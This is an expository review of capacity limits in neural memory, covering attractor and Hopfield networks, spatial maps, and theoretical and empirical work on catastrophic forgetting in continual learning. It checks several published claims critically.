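Khona and Fiete (2021) report in *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* that the number of arbitrary attractors a network can hold grows only in proportion to its number of neurons, under any learning rule. They estimate that if the roughly one million cells in a rat's hippocampus formed one such network, it could represent at most 100 square metres at a resolution of 10 centimetres. That is 10,000 positions, or one for every hundred cells.

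Dividing the network into modules allows many more states. Ten modules with ten stable states each have 10^10 combinations, and suitable connections between modules can make the combinations robust to noise. But the modules determine these states, and Khona and Fiete stress that one cannot choose them freely, so the limit on arbitrary memories still holds.

### Modern Hopfield networks and packings of the sphere

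Modern Hopfield networks can store exponentially many patterns by keeping them in an explicit list. Let the patterns be unit vectors x₁, …, x_n. Given a query q, the network weights each pattern x_j in proportion to exp(β x_j·q) and replaces q with the weighted average. In 2020 Hubert Ramsauer and colleagues pointed out that this update has the same form as attention in transformers.

Any set of well-separated points on the sphere can serve as the memories. If all pairs of stored vectors have inner products of at most 0.3 and the query is x₁, then every other vector has at most e^(−0.7β) times the weight of x₁. With 32 million vectors and β = 40, the others together have at most 0.000022 times the weight of x₁, so the output is almost exactly x₁.

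The parameter β also sets a resolution. If the network stores only two vectors, they have separate stable states only if they are more than 2/√β apart, which is 0.32 for β = 40. Closer vectors share a single stable state halfway between them. The capacity is therefore essentially a packing number of the sphere at this resolution, except that storing many patterns requires extra separation.

This capacity grows exponentially with the width but not with the number of parameters. Storing 32 million vectors of 768 coordinates takes about 25 billion numbers, and each additional memory takes another 768, whereas a classical network of 768 units has fewer than 600,000 weights.

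### Storing whole surfaces

Some memories are continuous. As a rat moves around a room, each place cell in its hippocampus is active in one region, its place field. The activity of all the cells traces out a surface with one point for each position. The fields are in unrelated places in a different room, so the network has to store another surface, or map.

Battaglia and Treves (1998), in *Attractor neural networks storing multiple space representations*, calculated how many maps a large network of N cells can store with a Hebbian rule. The weight between two cells is a sum over maps of a function that falls as the distance between their place fields grows. With very broad connections and every cell connected to every other, the capacity was about 0.03N maps for circular tracks and 0.0008N for two-dimensional environments. A network of 10,000 cells could therefore store about 300 tracks but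 only eight two-dimensional environments. Maps interfere less when each cell has few connections, and the corresponding capacities were 0.25 maps per connection on each cell for tracks and 0.44 for two-dimensional environments.

In Battaglia and Treves's more general model, enlarging the environment relative to the reach of the connections only logarithmically reduced the number of maps the network could store. A map of a larger environment contains more distinct patterns of activity, so they compare one map to a collection of ordinary memories.

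These capacities only guarantee that a localised "bump" of activity can form somewhere on each map. It may then drift to one of a few preferred positions. Battista and Monasson (2020), in *Capacity-resolution trade-off in the optimal learning of multiple low-dimensional manifolds*, required the network to keep p randomly chosen positions stable on each of L maps of dimension D. The resolution is the typical spacing between these positions, which is ε = p^(−1/D) if a map has sides of length 1. Instead of the Hebbian rule, they used support vector machines, which find the weights that keep every stored pattern as far as possible from instability.

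When p is small, the patterns are practically independent, so doubling p halves the number of maps. Once the place fields of neighbouring positions overlap, each new position adds less, because most of the cells are already doing the right thing. For large p, the greatest possible ratio of maps to cells falls only as

L/N ∝ 1/(log p)^D ∝ |log ε|^(−D).

Improving the resolution from ε to ε² therefore divides the number of maps, L, by 2^D. For two-dimensional maps, increasing the number of positions per map from 100 to 10,000 reduces L to a quarter, so the total number of stored positions rises 25-fold.

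Battista and Monasson derived this law from a statistical-mechanics calculation that approximates the interactions between maps, and compared it with simulations of 1,000 to 5,000 cells. In two dimensions, with each place field covering 30% of the map, a network with 0.05 maps per cell could store about 250 positions per map, and one with 0.02 maps per cell could store about 2,500. For 2,500 cells, that is 125 maps at a spacing of 0.063 or 50 maps at a spacing of 0.02. Storing ten times as many positions per map therefore reduced the number of maps by a factor of 2.5. The law predicts a factor of 2.0, and for independent patterns the factor would have been ten. The second network stores 125,000 positions, or 50 per cell, far more than the two per cell possible for unrelated patterns, only because the patterns for positions on the same map are so alike.

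In a network of fixed size, the law must stop holding at some resolution. On a one-dimensional map, the activity changes only where a place field begins or ends. N fields have 2N boundaries, so the map has at most 2N different activity patterns, however finely we divide it.

The simulations also trained on all the maps at once. Battista and Monasson tried an online rule, which presents one pattern at a time, but only for a single map. The number of presentations it needed was roughly proportional to p. These results don't show whether a network could reach the same capacity by learning the maps one after another.

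### Grid-like codes and noise

Finer resolution also makes each position less stable. In one simulation, Battista and Monasson stored a single two-dimensional map in 1,000 cells and added random errors to the updates. The bump of activity soon stuck at one position when the map had 30 stored positions, but wandered across the map when it had 300. So a count of positions that are stable without noise can greatly overstate how many a noisy network can remember.

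In *High-resolution spatial memory requires grid-cell-like neural codes*, Cotteret, Kymn and colleagues (2025) trace this problem to the length of the path that the activity follows as position changes, measured by how many times cells switch on or off. A cell with one place field switches at most twice, so N cells give a path of at most 2N switches. Adding more stable positions to this path brings them closer together.

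Grid cells, found in a neighbouring brain region, are active at many regularly spaced positions. If each cell has m active stretches, the path is m times as long, and the network can hold more stable positions without moving them closer together. Like the coil described earlier, the path is still one-dimensional but takes more balls to cover because it is longer. Random frequencies and offsets keep distant parts of the path from coming close together.

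Cotteret and colleagues tested such a code with 4,096 binary cells and a Hebbian rule. The cells form blocks in which exactly one cell is active at a time, and all the cells in a block share a spatial frequency. At each step, the simulation set a random 10% of the cells to 0 or 1 with equal probability. It also added fixed errors as large as the weights to the weights themselves. The network still resolved positions along a one-metre line to about a millimetre.

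This would be difficult with one place field per cell, because 4,096 cells would switch at most 8,192 times over the metre, or about eight times per millimetre. The noise flips about 205 cells at every step. The network's dynamics remove most of these errors, but an eight-cell difference is easily lost among them. A grid-like code with blocks of eight cells and about 62 active stretches per cell has roughly 500 switches per millimetre.

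| Study | Network and learning rule | Capacity or resolution | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battaglia and Treves | large, fully connected, Hebbian | 0.03 one-dimensional or 0.0008 two-dimensional maps per cell, resolution not guaranteed | interference between maps |
| Battista and Monasson | 2,500 cells, optimised weights | 125 two-dimensional maps with about 250 positions each, or 50 with about 2,500 | none in the capacity count |
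| Cotteret and colleagues | 4,096 cells, Hebbian, grid-like code | one line of 1 metre, resolved to about 1 millimetre | 10% of cells randomised at each step, plus errors in the weights |

Cotteret and colleagues also stored several surfaces in one network by adding their weight matrices. Distant points on the same surface interfere with each other as much as points on different surfaces do, so a longer path uses up capacity in the same way as extra maps. In simulations of a single line, the drift from the correct position shrank only as ω^(−0.85), where ω is the average frequency of the code. It would have shrunk as 1/ω if lengthening the path had no side effects. Cotteret and colleagues attribute the difference to interference from the additional states. A network that resolves each surface more finely in this way can therefore probably hold fewer of them.

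## The argument that growing experience exhausts a fixed-size model

Xin Li, a computer scientist at the University at Albany, has used covering numbers to argue that a fixed-size model whose experience keeps growing must eventually forget unless it merges old experiences. The argument first appeared on 20 December 2025 in Li's *The Geometry of Abstraction*. The definitions, proofs and experiments described below are from a later revision, retitled *The Urysohn Ladder*. Nobody seems to have published a reply, so the objections below have not been tested in print.

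### A path that outgrows its budget

Li treats everything a learner experiences as a path, with one point for each moment. On a "flat" path, the distance from the first moment to the latest grows in proportion to the time elapsed. To keep past moments distinguishable at resolution ε, the learner has to cover the path with balls of radius ε. Li calls the covering number of the path its effective capacity demand, and states that a system with a "hardware budget" d can stably represent the path only if

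N(ε) ≤ d.

Covering a straight path of length L takes about L/(2ε) balls of radius ε, so a path longer than 2εd needs more than the d balls available. With ε = 6 and d = 768, that limit is 9,216. Li argues that beyond this length the system must either use a coarser resolution or let parts of the path overlap, and that this overlap is catastrophic forgetting. Widening the network or replaying old data only postpones the problem, because the resources needed still grow in proportion to L.

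Li's remedy is to shorten the path. Once the learner has validated a stretch of experience, it treats all the points on that stretch as a single point, called a token. For example, a commuter might stop remembering each turn of a familiar route and remember only the trip. The learner then merges groups of tokens into higher-level tokens, and so on. Li assumes that each level reduces the covering number by at least some factor ρ greater than 1:

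N_(k+1) ≤ N_k/ρ.

It follows that N₁ ≤ N₀/ρ, then N₂ ≤ N₁/ρ ≤ N₀/ρ², and after D levels

N_D ≤ ρ^(−D) · N₀.

The right-hand side is at most d when ρ^D is at least N₀/d, so log_ρ(N₀/d) levels, rounded up, are enough. Suppose ε = 6 and the path is 12 million units long, so that N₀ is a million. If d = 768 and each level halves the count, 10 levels leave 977 balls, which is too many, and 11 leave 488. A path a thousand times as long needs only 10 more levels. Li calls this result the Bounded Capacity Theorem and concludes that a system of fixed width can handle unlimited experience if the depth of its hierarchy grows as the logarithm of L.

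### What the budget counts

The inequality N(ε) ≤ d compares a number of balls with a budget, so d must be a number of things that can each hold one ball. Li uses d to mean the dimension of the representation in GPT-2 and the capacity of the shared parameters in a system that learns many tasks. Li also interprets the limit of about seven items on human working memory as a budget of this kind, which makes d a number of items.

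The inequality holds for a memory with d slots that each record one ball, but not when d is the number of coordinates, because the number of balls that fit in a bounded region grows exponentially with its dimension. Li cites Cover's theorem in support, but Cover's limit of two points per coordinate applies to a linear readout that has to reproduce randomly chosen labels, which is much harder than keeping points apart.

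If d is a number of bits, the limit depends on what the system has to do. Twenty bits are enough to identify one ball among a million. Recording an arbitrary yes-or-no answer for each of the million balls takes a million bits, and this requirement does grow in proportion to the number of balls. But the smallest GPT-2 has 124 million parameters, which at 16 bits each hold about two billion bits, so the limit would be around two billion balls instead of 768.

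### Straight paths in bounded regions

Li proves linear growth for a path that is isometric to a line segment, meaning the distance between any two points on the path equals the length of the path between them. A bounded space cannot contain an endless path like this. If all activations stay within 60 units of the origin, a straight segment is at most 120 units long, and ten balls of radius 6 cover it. A longer path has to bend, and its covering number depends on where it goes.

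The path may return to places it has already visited. A path that goes round a circle of radius 10 a thousand times is 62,832 units long. At ε = 0.1, the formula L/(2ε) gives about 314,000 balls, but the 315 balls that cover one lap cover every lap. Measuring distance along the path would separate the laps, but the learner needs that only if it has to remember on which lap something happened.

If the path keeps visiting new places instead, the count can grow linearly for a very long time. In 768 dimensions, covering a ball of radius 60 takes at least 10^768 balls of radius 6. But this also means the larger ball has room for at least 10^768 points more than 6 apart, so no path of realistic length has to overlap itself.

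Li tested the linear growth on GPT-2 by recording its 768-dimensional vectors for contexts of 64 to 1,024 text tokens. With a greedy net at ε = 6, the number of balls rose by about 0.35 per token, or about 360 at GPT-2's limit of 1,024 tokens. Li's inequality predicts problems once the number passes 768, which would take about 2,200 tokens, so the experiment never reached that point.

At a finer resolution, the count would exceed 768, because each distinct vector eventually needs its own ball. But GPT-2 computes and keeps separate vectors for each token, so it can process 1,024 tokens without running out of room. The rising count is evidence against overload, because it measures how many states GPT-2's activations keep apart. If a lack of room were forcing states together, the count would level off as the context grew.

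The slot interpretation is easier to test because some models have countable slots. In a transformer, each attention head finds relevant earlier tokens by comparing a query with their "keys". *Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026) describes models whose keys are discrete codes, so a head needs only one dictionary entry for each distinct code. The table gives the average number of entries per head over 32 held-out stretches of text.

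| Parameters | After 2k tokens | After 16k tokens | After 256k tokens | Increase from 2k to 256k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 million | 58 | 176 | 700 | 12-fold |
| 77 million | 144 | 561 | 2,869 | 20-fold |
| 162 million | 190 | 767 | 4,209 | 22-fold |

The number of entries grew roughly as the length of the text to a power between 0.5 and 0.64, whereas linear growth would have meant a 128-fold increase. Over the last doubling of the text length, the smallest model added one entry per head for about every 650 tokens. The counts had not levelled off, so a fixed number of slots could still run out, but much later than with linear growth. Tokens with the same code share an entry, so these counts already include some merging of the kind Li recommends.

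### What the theorem assumes

The algebra behind the Bounded Capacity Theorem is correct, but the theorem assumes the compression it is supposed to guarantee. Whether a learner can reduce the count by a factor of ρ at every level, without losing anything it needs, depends on the experience and on what the learner must later do with it.

In the example with a million balls, 11 halvings leave 488 tokens, so each token stands for about 2,048 balls. To recover what happened within a token, the learner has to keep the lower levels. These contain a million balls, then 500,000, then 250,000 and so on, for a total of nearly two million, compared with one million in the unmerged path. If the learner discards the lower levels, it can no longer tell apart the balls that share a token. The theorem therefore limits the size of the top level but not the total memory needed to preserve the details.

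Li replies that merging removes only distinctions that no longer matter. A separate theorem, based on Urysohn's lemma from topology, makes this precise for two groups of experiences, A and B. Suppose a continuous function equals 0 on A and 1 on B. If the learner merges two points only when the function has the same value at both, A and B remain separate at every level.

For a single yes-or-no question, this can save a lot of memory. The learner can merge everything with the answer "yes" into one token and everything with the answer "no" into another, however long the path is. With ten independent questions, there may be 1,024 combinations of answers, each needing its own token, and with 20 there may be more than a million. The number of tokens therefore depends on how many experiences the learner will have to treat differently. In continual learning, it usually has to merge experiences before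 it knows which differences will matter for later tasks.

Li acknowledges that the method assumes inputs close together in the original representation mean the same thing, and that where this fails, it can merge inputs that should stay separate. Li also acknowledges that the method needs a signal that a region is ready to merge. In Li's experiments, this signal was classification accuracy on held-out data within each region, which requires labels that may not be available in continual learning.

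In one experiment, merging images of the same class made the classes easier to separate without adding dimensions. Li trained small networks to produce 64-dimensional representations of MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, with an objective that pulls images of the same class together. As Li strengthened the pull, the accuracy of a linear readout rose to over 99% on MNIST and over 75% on CIFAR-10. However, labels determined which images to pull together, and the networks did not learn a sequence of tasks.

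### Merging GPT-2's states by halves

To test the theorem itself, Li merged the GPT-2 vectors over up to eight levels. Each level replaced adjacent vectors that were close together with their average, which roughly halved the length of the sequence. Li reports that the covering number fell by about half per level, as predicted, and that the count at the top level stayed roughly constant for all context lengths. Li describes this as direct validation of the theorem.

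However, n vectors never need more than n balls, so halving the sequence also halves the largest possible count. For 1,024 tokens, with a starting count of about 360:

| Number of halvings | Vectors left, and so the largest possible count | Count if it halves each time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | 360 |
| 1 | 512 | 180 |
| 3 | 128 | 45 |
| 5 | 32 | 11 |
| 8 | 4 | 1.4 |

After eight halvings, a context of 1,024 tokens has four vectors left, one of 512 has two, and one of 256 has one. The top-level count must therefore be between 1 and 4 for every context in the experiment, even if the vectors are random.

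The intermediate counts are more informative because they are lower than the limit in the second column requires. They suggest that merging lost distinctions early. The original 1,024 vectors fitted into about 360 balls, so many were redundant at this resolution. If the first round of merging had removed only redundant vectors, the remaining 512 could still have needed nearly 360 balls. The count was only around 180, which suggests that averaging had already brought distinguishable states together. By the top level, the 360 or so centres of the greedy net, which all started more than 6 apart, share at most four vectors, or about 90 centres per vector.

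Merging neighbours can still be a reasonable way to compress a context. *CentroidKV* (2025) reports that in Llama-2-7B-32K, a larger language model, tokens with very similar keys tend to be near one another in the text. The pattern held across layers and heads in 4,000-token samples from Wikipedia articles. Some of what merging removes may therefore be redundant. A covering number cannot distinguish useful compression from lost information, so finding out how much is redundant would require measuring how well the model predicts text from the merged vectors at each level.

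### Forgetting and separate copies

The model's weights never change in the GPT-2 experiment, so it doesn't test whether overload causes forgetting. Forgetting in continual learning usually results from updates to the weights, and it can happen long before a model reaches its capacity. The one-parameter model f(x) = wx, for example, forgot its first task as soon as it learned a second one with opposite answers.

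Li studied forgetting on Permuted-MNIST, a standard test in which each task shuffles the 784 pixels of every digit image in its own fixed way. A four-layer network learned five such tasks in sequence. With ordinary training, its accuracy on the first task fell to about 20% (random guessing would give 10%). Elastic weight consolidation, which discourages changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, kept average accuracy over the five tasks at about 70%. The network was the same size with both methods, so a lack of capacity probably wasn't the main reason it forgot the first task under ordinary training.

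Li's method, parity partitioning, divides the network's layers into two sets. It trains one set, the "scaffold", on the first task and freezes it. It retrains the other set, the "flow", from scratch for each task and saves a copy. To perform an old task, the system loads the copy for that task. Accuracy on every task stayed above 95%, with no forgetting.

The saved parameters never change, so the network computes the same function whenever the system loads them. As Li notes, the method has zero forgetting "by construction". Li's proof refers to topological features of odd and even dimension, but this simpler explanation is enough. The method does require the system to know which copy to load.

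The drawback is that storage grows with every task. In a larger version of the test, Li used networks of about 401,000 parameters and up to 100 tasks. The scaffold contained about a third of the parameters, and each task added its own copy of the rest.

| Tasks | Parameters stored with a shared scaffold | Parameters stored with a full network per task |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.8 million | 4.0 million |
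| 100 | 27.1 million | 40.1 million |

Sharing the scaffold cuts storage by up to a third, but storage still grows nearly in proportion to the number of tasks. Li criticises other approaches for the same kind of growth. The experiment also doesn't support the Bounded Capacity Theorem, because Li sets the top-level covering number equal to the number of tasks, so the demand grows with each new task.

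Each extra task adds about 270,000 parameters, or 1.08 megabytes at 32 bits per parameter. The 1,000 images that Li used to train each task take 0.78 megabytes at one byte per pixel. Keeping the images would therefore have required less storage, although the system would have had to train on them again before it could use them. Li acknowledges that storage grows with the number of tasks and that the method is untested at the scale of large pretrained models, where the hierarchy would need many more levels.

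### Contexts and places to keep them

The argument is strongest when both sides of the inequality count the same thing. A follow-up paper, *Structural Learning Theory* (Li, 2026), defines the "width" w of a problem as the smallest number of regions, or cells, into which one can divide the inputs so that a single predictor works in each. A predictor works in a cell if its average loss there is at most δ and its output changes by at most γ times the distance between inputs, where γ is less than 1. This width is unrelated to the number of units in a layer. If the learner has K cells and K is less than w, some error remains however much data it gets.

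Li gives the example of a robot that moves between rooms with different floors, so the same motor command has different effects. Suppose that a command moves the robot 1, 2, 3 or 4 metres depending on the room, that the robot spends equal time in all four rooms, and that its inputs differ by only 0.01 from one room to the next. A predictor with γ below 1 must then give almost the same answer in every room it covers. Four predictors can be exactly right. With fewer, some rooms must share a predictor, and more data cannot reduce the resulting error, which averages about 0.25 metres over the four rooms with three predictors, about 0.5 metres with two and about 1 metre with one.

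The example supports the claim that some error remains when K is less than w, but contradicts Li's further prediction that adding separate predictors helps only once K reaches w. Going from one predictor to two halves the error, although the problem needs four. The limit also depends on the restriction on γ. A single predictor whose output could change sharply with small differences between inputs might handle all four rooms, but it would be sensitive to noise.

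*The Metric Slingshot* (Li, 2026) also requires K to be at least the width w, but defines width for problems on a compact space, which has a finite covering number at every resolution. If the correct answer changes by at most Λ times the distance between inputs, then within a ball of radius δ/Λ it differs from its value at the centre by at most δ. A constant predictor is therefore accurate enough in each ball, so w is at most N(δ/Λ). Longer experience of the same problem doesn't increase w, so it doesn't require more cells. The width can grow only if the problem changes, for example because new tasks require different answers to the same inputs.

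Permuted-MNIST does change in this way, but the number of tasks alone doesn't determine how much memory they need. The tasks differ only in the order of the pixels, and there are 784! possible orders, so recording one takes about 6,400 bits. Li's method uses about 8.6 million bits for each new task, more than 1,300 times as many. A system could instead keep one digit classifier and a list of permutations, and undo the right permutation before classifying an image. One more 401,000-parameter network takes up about 12.8 million bits, enough to store some 2,000 permutations. That space would still fill up eventually, and the learner would first have to work out each permutation from examples. Other researchers have proved lower bounds on the memory that continual learning requires, but these are stated in bits rather than balls.

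## Bounds on how many tasks a fixed-size learner can retain

Li's covering-number criterion compares a number of balls with a budget whose units are unclear. *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning* (Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng, 2022) avoids this problem by proving a bound in bits. It shows that, for some classes of functions, a learner that sees each task only once needs memory that grows in proportion to the number of tasks.

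### The memory bound

In this setting, a task is a source of examples, each labeled 0 or 1. The learner can draw any number of examples during a task, but it can carry only m bits from one task to the next. After the last task, it must use only those bits to produce a function that, with probability at least 0.99, has error at most ε on every task. A single function in the class fits all the tasks perfectly, so the tasks are consistent with each other.

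Let b be the number of bits needed to write down one input. For any k and d, any ε up to 0.01 and any large enough b, there is a class of VC dimension 2d on which every learner facing k + 1 tasks needs at least a constant times

kdb/ε

bits of memory. A very simple method nearly achieves this. Apart from logarithmic factors, d/ε examples are enough to learn one task, and each takes b bits to store. A learner can keep that many examples from every task and look for a function that fits them all at the end. For these classes, no method does much better than keeping a training set for each task.

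Storing the final function takes much less memory than finding it. A class of VC dimension d contains at most about 2^(db) functions, up to a constant in the exponent, so roughly db bits can identify any of them. With k = 100, d = 10, b = 100 and ε = 0.01, and ignoring constants, that is 1,000 bits, while the learner needs 10 million bits to find the right function. The metric entropy of the class gives only the smaller number, because it measures the memory needed for the final function but not for the evidence the learner must keep until it can choose one.

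The theorem applies to specially built classes, and some other classes require much less memory. Suppose every function labels inputs 1 above some cutoff and 0 below it. The learner needs to remember only the largest input it has seen with label 0 and the smallest with label 1. Storing these two b-bit inputs takes 2b bits for any number of tasks.

### A game with three players

The proof turns continual learning into a communication game. In its simplest version, the inputs form k blocks of d cells each, and each cell contains kd points. Every function in the class has one special block. In each cell of that block, one point has label 1 and the rest have label 0. All points in the other blocks have label 1.

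Alice holds the first k tasks. Task i consists of one random point from each cell of block i, all labeled 1. Bob holds the last task, which contains half the points in each cell of a single block, all labeled 0 and none of them Alice's. Charlie receives a point from Bob's block and must give its label. The point is equally likely to be Alice's or Bob's.

The players can use any continual learner as a strategy. Alice runs the learner on her tasks and sends its memory to Bob, who runs it on the last task and sends the updated memory to Charlie. Charlie reconstructs the learned function and applies it to the point. The learner's memory must therefore be at least as large as the messages the game requires.

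Alice doesn't know which block is special. Labelling everything 1 is correct for all her tasks, so she can't tell from her data which of her kd points will matter. If her message is much shorter than kd bits, it contains almost no information about a typical point. Bob must then describe his own half of the cell, which also takes on the order of kd bits.

The game needs Charlie because it would be too easy with only Alice and Bob. Alice could send Bob the index of any function that fits her tasks, which takes about db bits, and Bob could correct that function wherever it disagreed with his data. The corrected function would be accurate on every task, but its description could be very long. A learner would have to store that description, so the game counts its length by having Bob send it to Charlie.

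This version gives a bound of only kd bits, because Alice can shorten her description of each point. She can divide a cell into 100 random groups and send only the number of the group that contains her point. If Charlie answers 1 for every point in that group, he errs on only one in a hundred of Bob's points, however large the cell is. Chen and colleagues prevent this by replacing Alice's points with lines in a finite grid. Recognising points on an unknown line takes a number of bits proportional to b. The full construction also has about k/ε blocks instead of k, which gives the remaining factor.

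### Revisiting the tasks

The requirement falls sharply if the learner can go through the whole sequence several times. With c passes, Chen and colleagues give an algorithm that needs about

(k/ε)^(2/c) · db

bits, apart from logarithmic factors and powers of c. In the example, k/ε is 10,000, so the factor multiplying db is 100 for four passes and 10 for eight. Each pass trains a rough classifier on a small number of examples, chosen with more weight on those that the earlier classifiers got wrong. The final function is a majority vote.

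Such a vote usually isn't a member of the original class. If the learner has to return a member, some classes require roughly kdb/(c³ε) bits, so extra passes help much less. The proof encodes a chain of pointers in the tasks, and a learner with little memory can follow only about one link per pass.

Chen and colleagues suggest that these results favour replay, which mixes old examples into training on new tasks. However, a replay buffer takes up memory, while revisiting the original source does not. A robot that returns to the same rooms can therefore benefit from the multi-pass result, but if a model sees each document only once, its developers must store the documents outside its memory for it to benefit.

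### Balls on a sphere of parameters

Even with unlimited access to old data, a single network can retain all the tasks only if some setting of its parameters works for every one of them. In *Effect of Spherical Parameter Space on Number of Non-Forgetting Tasks*, Mirhosseini (2026) models this as a question about overlapping balls. The d parameters form a point on a sphere of radius √d, which is roughly where randomly initialised weights lie when d is large. Each task has a best point on the sphere, and the network retains the task at any point where the task's loss is within ηd of its minimum.

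If the loss rises as λ/2 times the squared distance from the best point, where λ is the curvature, the acceptable points form a ball. Its radius, measured as an angle at the centre of the sphere, is

r = √(2η/λ).

When all tasks have the same curvature, their balls share a point exactly when one ball of radius r covers all the best points, meaning that the covering number of those points at resolution r is 1.

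In high dimensions, the best points of T unrelated tasks lie in nearly perpendicular directions. The point closest to all of them lies in the direction of their sum, at an angle of arccos(1/√T) from each. The balls of radius r around the best points share this point if the angle is less than r, which requires T < 1/cos² r. With r = 85°, the balls of up to 131 tasks share a point. Doubling the curvature reduces r to about 60° and the limit to four tasks.

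Mirhosseini represents similarity between tasks by scattering their best points around cluster centres, at a typical angle a. The theorem states that if a is less than r and

T < 1/cos²(r − a),

the balls share a point with probability tending to 1 as d grows. Here r is the smallest of the radii, which belongs to the task with the highest curvature. For r = 85°, increasing a from 0° to 10° lowers the guaranteed number of tasks from 131 to 14.

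Tighter clusters appear to allow more tasks here only because of the method of proof. In the model, the number of clusters grows without limit as d increases, so a fixed number of randomly chosen tasks almost certainly come from different clusters. Their best points are then as unrelated as they would be without clusters, and the limit is 1/cos² r for any a. Similarity helps when the tasks come from the same cluster. If a is less than r, the centre of that cluster is acceptable for any fixed number of its tasks.

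The theorem proves only that the shared region is nonempty below the bound. When *a* > 0, the region can remain nonempty well above the bound, although Mirhosseini describes the bound as the point at which the region becomes empty.

Adding parameters doesn't raise the limit, because the limit is derived by assuming that the loss curves equally in every direction, which Mirhosseini calls the worst case for learning a new task. If each task instead fixed only 100 independent linear combinations of the parameters, a learner with a million parameters could exactly satisfy up to 10,000 tasks.

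A shared region can also be too small to find without data from earlier tasks. With d = 1,000 and r = 85°, about 0.3% of the sphere is acceptable for one task, but a fraction of about 7 × 10^(−11) is acceptable for four unrelated tasks at once. Training on the fourth task alone does not steer a learner toward this shared region.

### Overlap in Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

Tasks can also avoid interfering with each other by using different parameters. Kolmogorov–Arnold networks have a trainable function of one variable on each connection. Each function is a spline made of short pieces, so changing one piece affects its output only for a narrow range of inputs. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Rahman, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a task loses nothing if later tasks never activate the same parts of the splines. Otherwise, the paper's bound on forgetting is proportional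 to the length of the overlap.

They estimate this overlap with a covering number. If the inputs of a task form a surface of dimension D, about r^(−D) balls of radius r cover it. They assume that each spline is active in only one of these balls, which is chosen uniformly at random and independently for each task. The probability that a given place is active is then of order r^D. For tasks of dimensions D₁ and D₂, the expected overlap is of order

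r^(D₁ + D₂).

Rahman and colleagues conclude that forgetting grows exponentially with dimension, but their formula implies that it shrinks when r is below 1. At r = 0.1, the overlap is of order 0.01 for two one-dimensional tasks and 10^(−10) for two five-dimensional ones. The random placement is also hard to justify, because a spline's input is a single number whatever the dimension of the data. Another result in the paper fits one-dimensional inputs better. If two tasks activate random intervals of lengths s₁ and s₂ on a line of length 1, the expected overlap is s₁s₂. Varied data may activate longer intervals, and increasing both lengths from 0.2 to 0.8 raises the expected overlap from 0.04 to 0.64.

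The experiments on addition support the link between overlap and forgetting. A small network learned five tasks in sequence, first adding 1 to the digits from 1 to 9, then adding 2, and so on. With splines on a grid of 10 intervals, the loss on the first task rose by 0.68 by the end of the sequence, and the loss on the fourth rose by 0.25. Dividing each increase by the task's total overlap with later tasks gave a ratio between 0.15 and 0.18 for all four earlier tasks. A grid of 20 intervals reduced the increases for the first and fourth tasks to 0.57 and 0.16.

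When the network added the same numbers in binary, one bit at a time, forgetting stayed below 0.000001. All five tasks used the same few combinations of bits, so they must have overlapped heavily. But they also followed the same rule, so by learning the first task, the network nearly learned the others. Overlapping tasks can therefore cause forgetting only if they require different outputs.

The evidence on dimension is weaker. Rahman and colleagues compared image datasets at several sizes and found that the logarithm of forgetting divided by the "intrinsic dimension" was roughly constant within each dataset. But they calculated this dimension as the base-2 logarithm of the number of pixels times the number of brightness or colour levels, so enlarging an image would raise it without adding any independent way for the image to vary. At the largest settings, their ratios also imply more forgetting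 on MNIST than on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of more varied photographs, although the paper describes MNIST as having the lowest intrinsic dimension.

In a direct comparison, image classifiers with spline layers generally retained more than ones with ordinary layers on small samples from CIFAR-10, but the ordinary layers did better on Tiny-ImageNet. Spline-based adapters for editing facts in the language model Llama 2 often retained more edits than standard adapters, especially at the larger of two adapter sizes. But the spline-based adapters had about nine times as many trainable parameters, which could explain some of their advantage.

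### Context Channel Capacity

Cheng (2026), in *Context Channel Capacity*, claims a far more general result, an "impossibility triangle": no learner that updates one set of parameters task by task can avoid all forgetting if it has a fixed number of parameters and no access to old data.

The proof is that if K independent tasks each need at least R bits and the parameters can store C bits, the tasks cannot all fit once K exceeds C/R. This is correct, but it applies equally to a network that trains on all the tasks together, so it cannot explain why sequential training is worse.

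Cheng's own experiments are also far from the limit. They use Split-MNIST, a sequence of five tasks with two digits each. The standard network has about 235,000 parameters, or 7.5 million bits at 32 bits per parameter. Five equally demanding tasks would exceed this storage only if each needed more than 1.5 million bits.

Cheng's second result concerns the "context", a signal that tells the system which task it is performing. The context channel capacity, C_ctx, is the largest amount of information that the context can give about the parameters used for prediction. For K equally likely tasks, Cheng states that

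forgetting ≥ (1 − C_ctx/log₂ K) × maximum forgetting.

Cheng's measurements contradict the prediction that a system without a context signal, which has C_ctx = 0, always shows maximal forgetting. Forgetting in the table is the average drop from a task's best accuracy to its final accuracy.

| Method | C_ctx (estimated) | Final accuracy | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sequential training | 0 | 18.7% | 97.1% |
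| Elastic weight consolidation | 0 | 18.9% | 97.6% |
| Learning without Forgetting (imitates the earlier model's outputs) | 0 | 24.2% | 54.8% |
| Replay of stored examples | 0 | 85.9% | 12.5% |
| CFlow (adjusts parameters from a learned starting point) | 0 | 92.4% | 6.1% |
| Hypernetwork (generates parameters from the context) | 0.98 | 98.8% | 0.0% |

The proof wrongly assumes that good parameters for one task must be bad for the others, so that a system has to identify a task before it can perform it. A network that recognises all ten digits performs all five tasks with the same parameters. The proof also mistakenly drops a −1 from the numerator of a lower bound, which makes the bound too large. For five tasks without a context signal, the correct expression gives 66% of the maximum forgetting instead of 100%, and forgetting with replay and CFlow is still well below that.

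The hypernetwork's parameters come from training on all the tasks together, as Cheng explains, so its perfect retention does not show that it can learn continually. Giving it the wrong context lowers accuracy by 97.6 percentage points. This supports the narrower conclusion that a system can keep conflicting tasks apart if it receives the identity of the current task. Li's method of loading a saved copy for each task also requires this information.

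### Changes inside the network

A drop in accuracy on an old task doesn't show whether a network has lost its representation of the task or only the final step that turns that representation into an answer. To separate these possibilities, Kim, Kim and Sohn (2025), in *Measuring Representational Shifts in Continual Learning*, trained networks with nine blocks of layers on sequences of 50 tasks, using labelled photographs from Split-CIFAR100 and a reduced version of ImageNet. They then trained a new linear classifier on each block's activations for the first task and compared its accuracy before and after the other 49 tasks.

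On both datasets, the loss of accuracy at the final block grew over about the first ten additional tasks and then levelled off. On Split-CIFAR100, later blocks reached this plateau sooner than earlier ones, and wider networks took longer to reach it. Later blocks also lost more accuracy in total. These results compare layers within one network, so they don't show that networks with more layers forget more.

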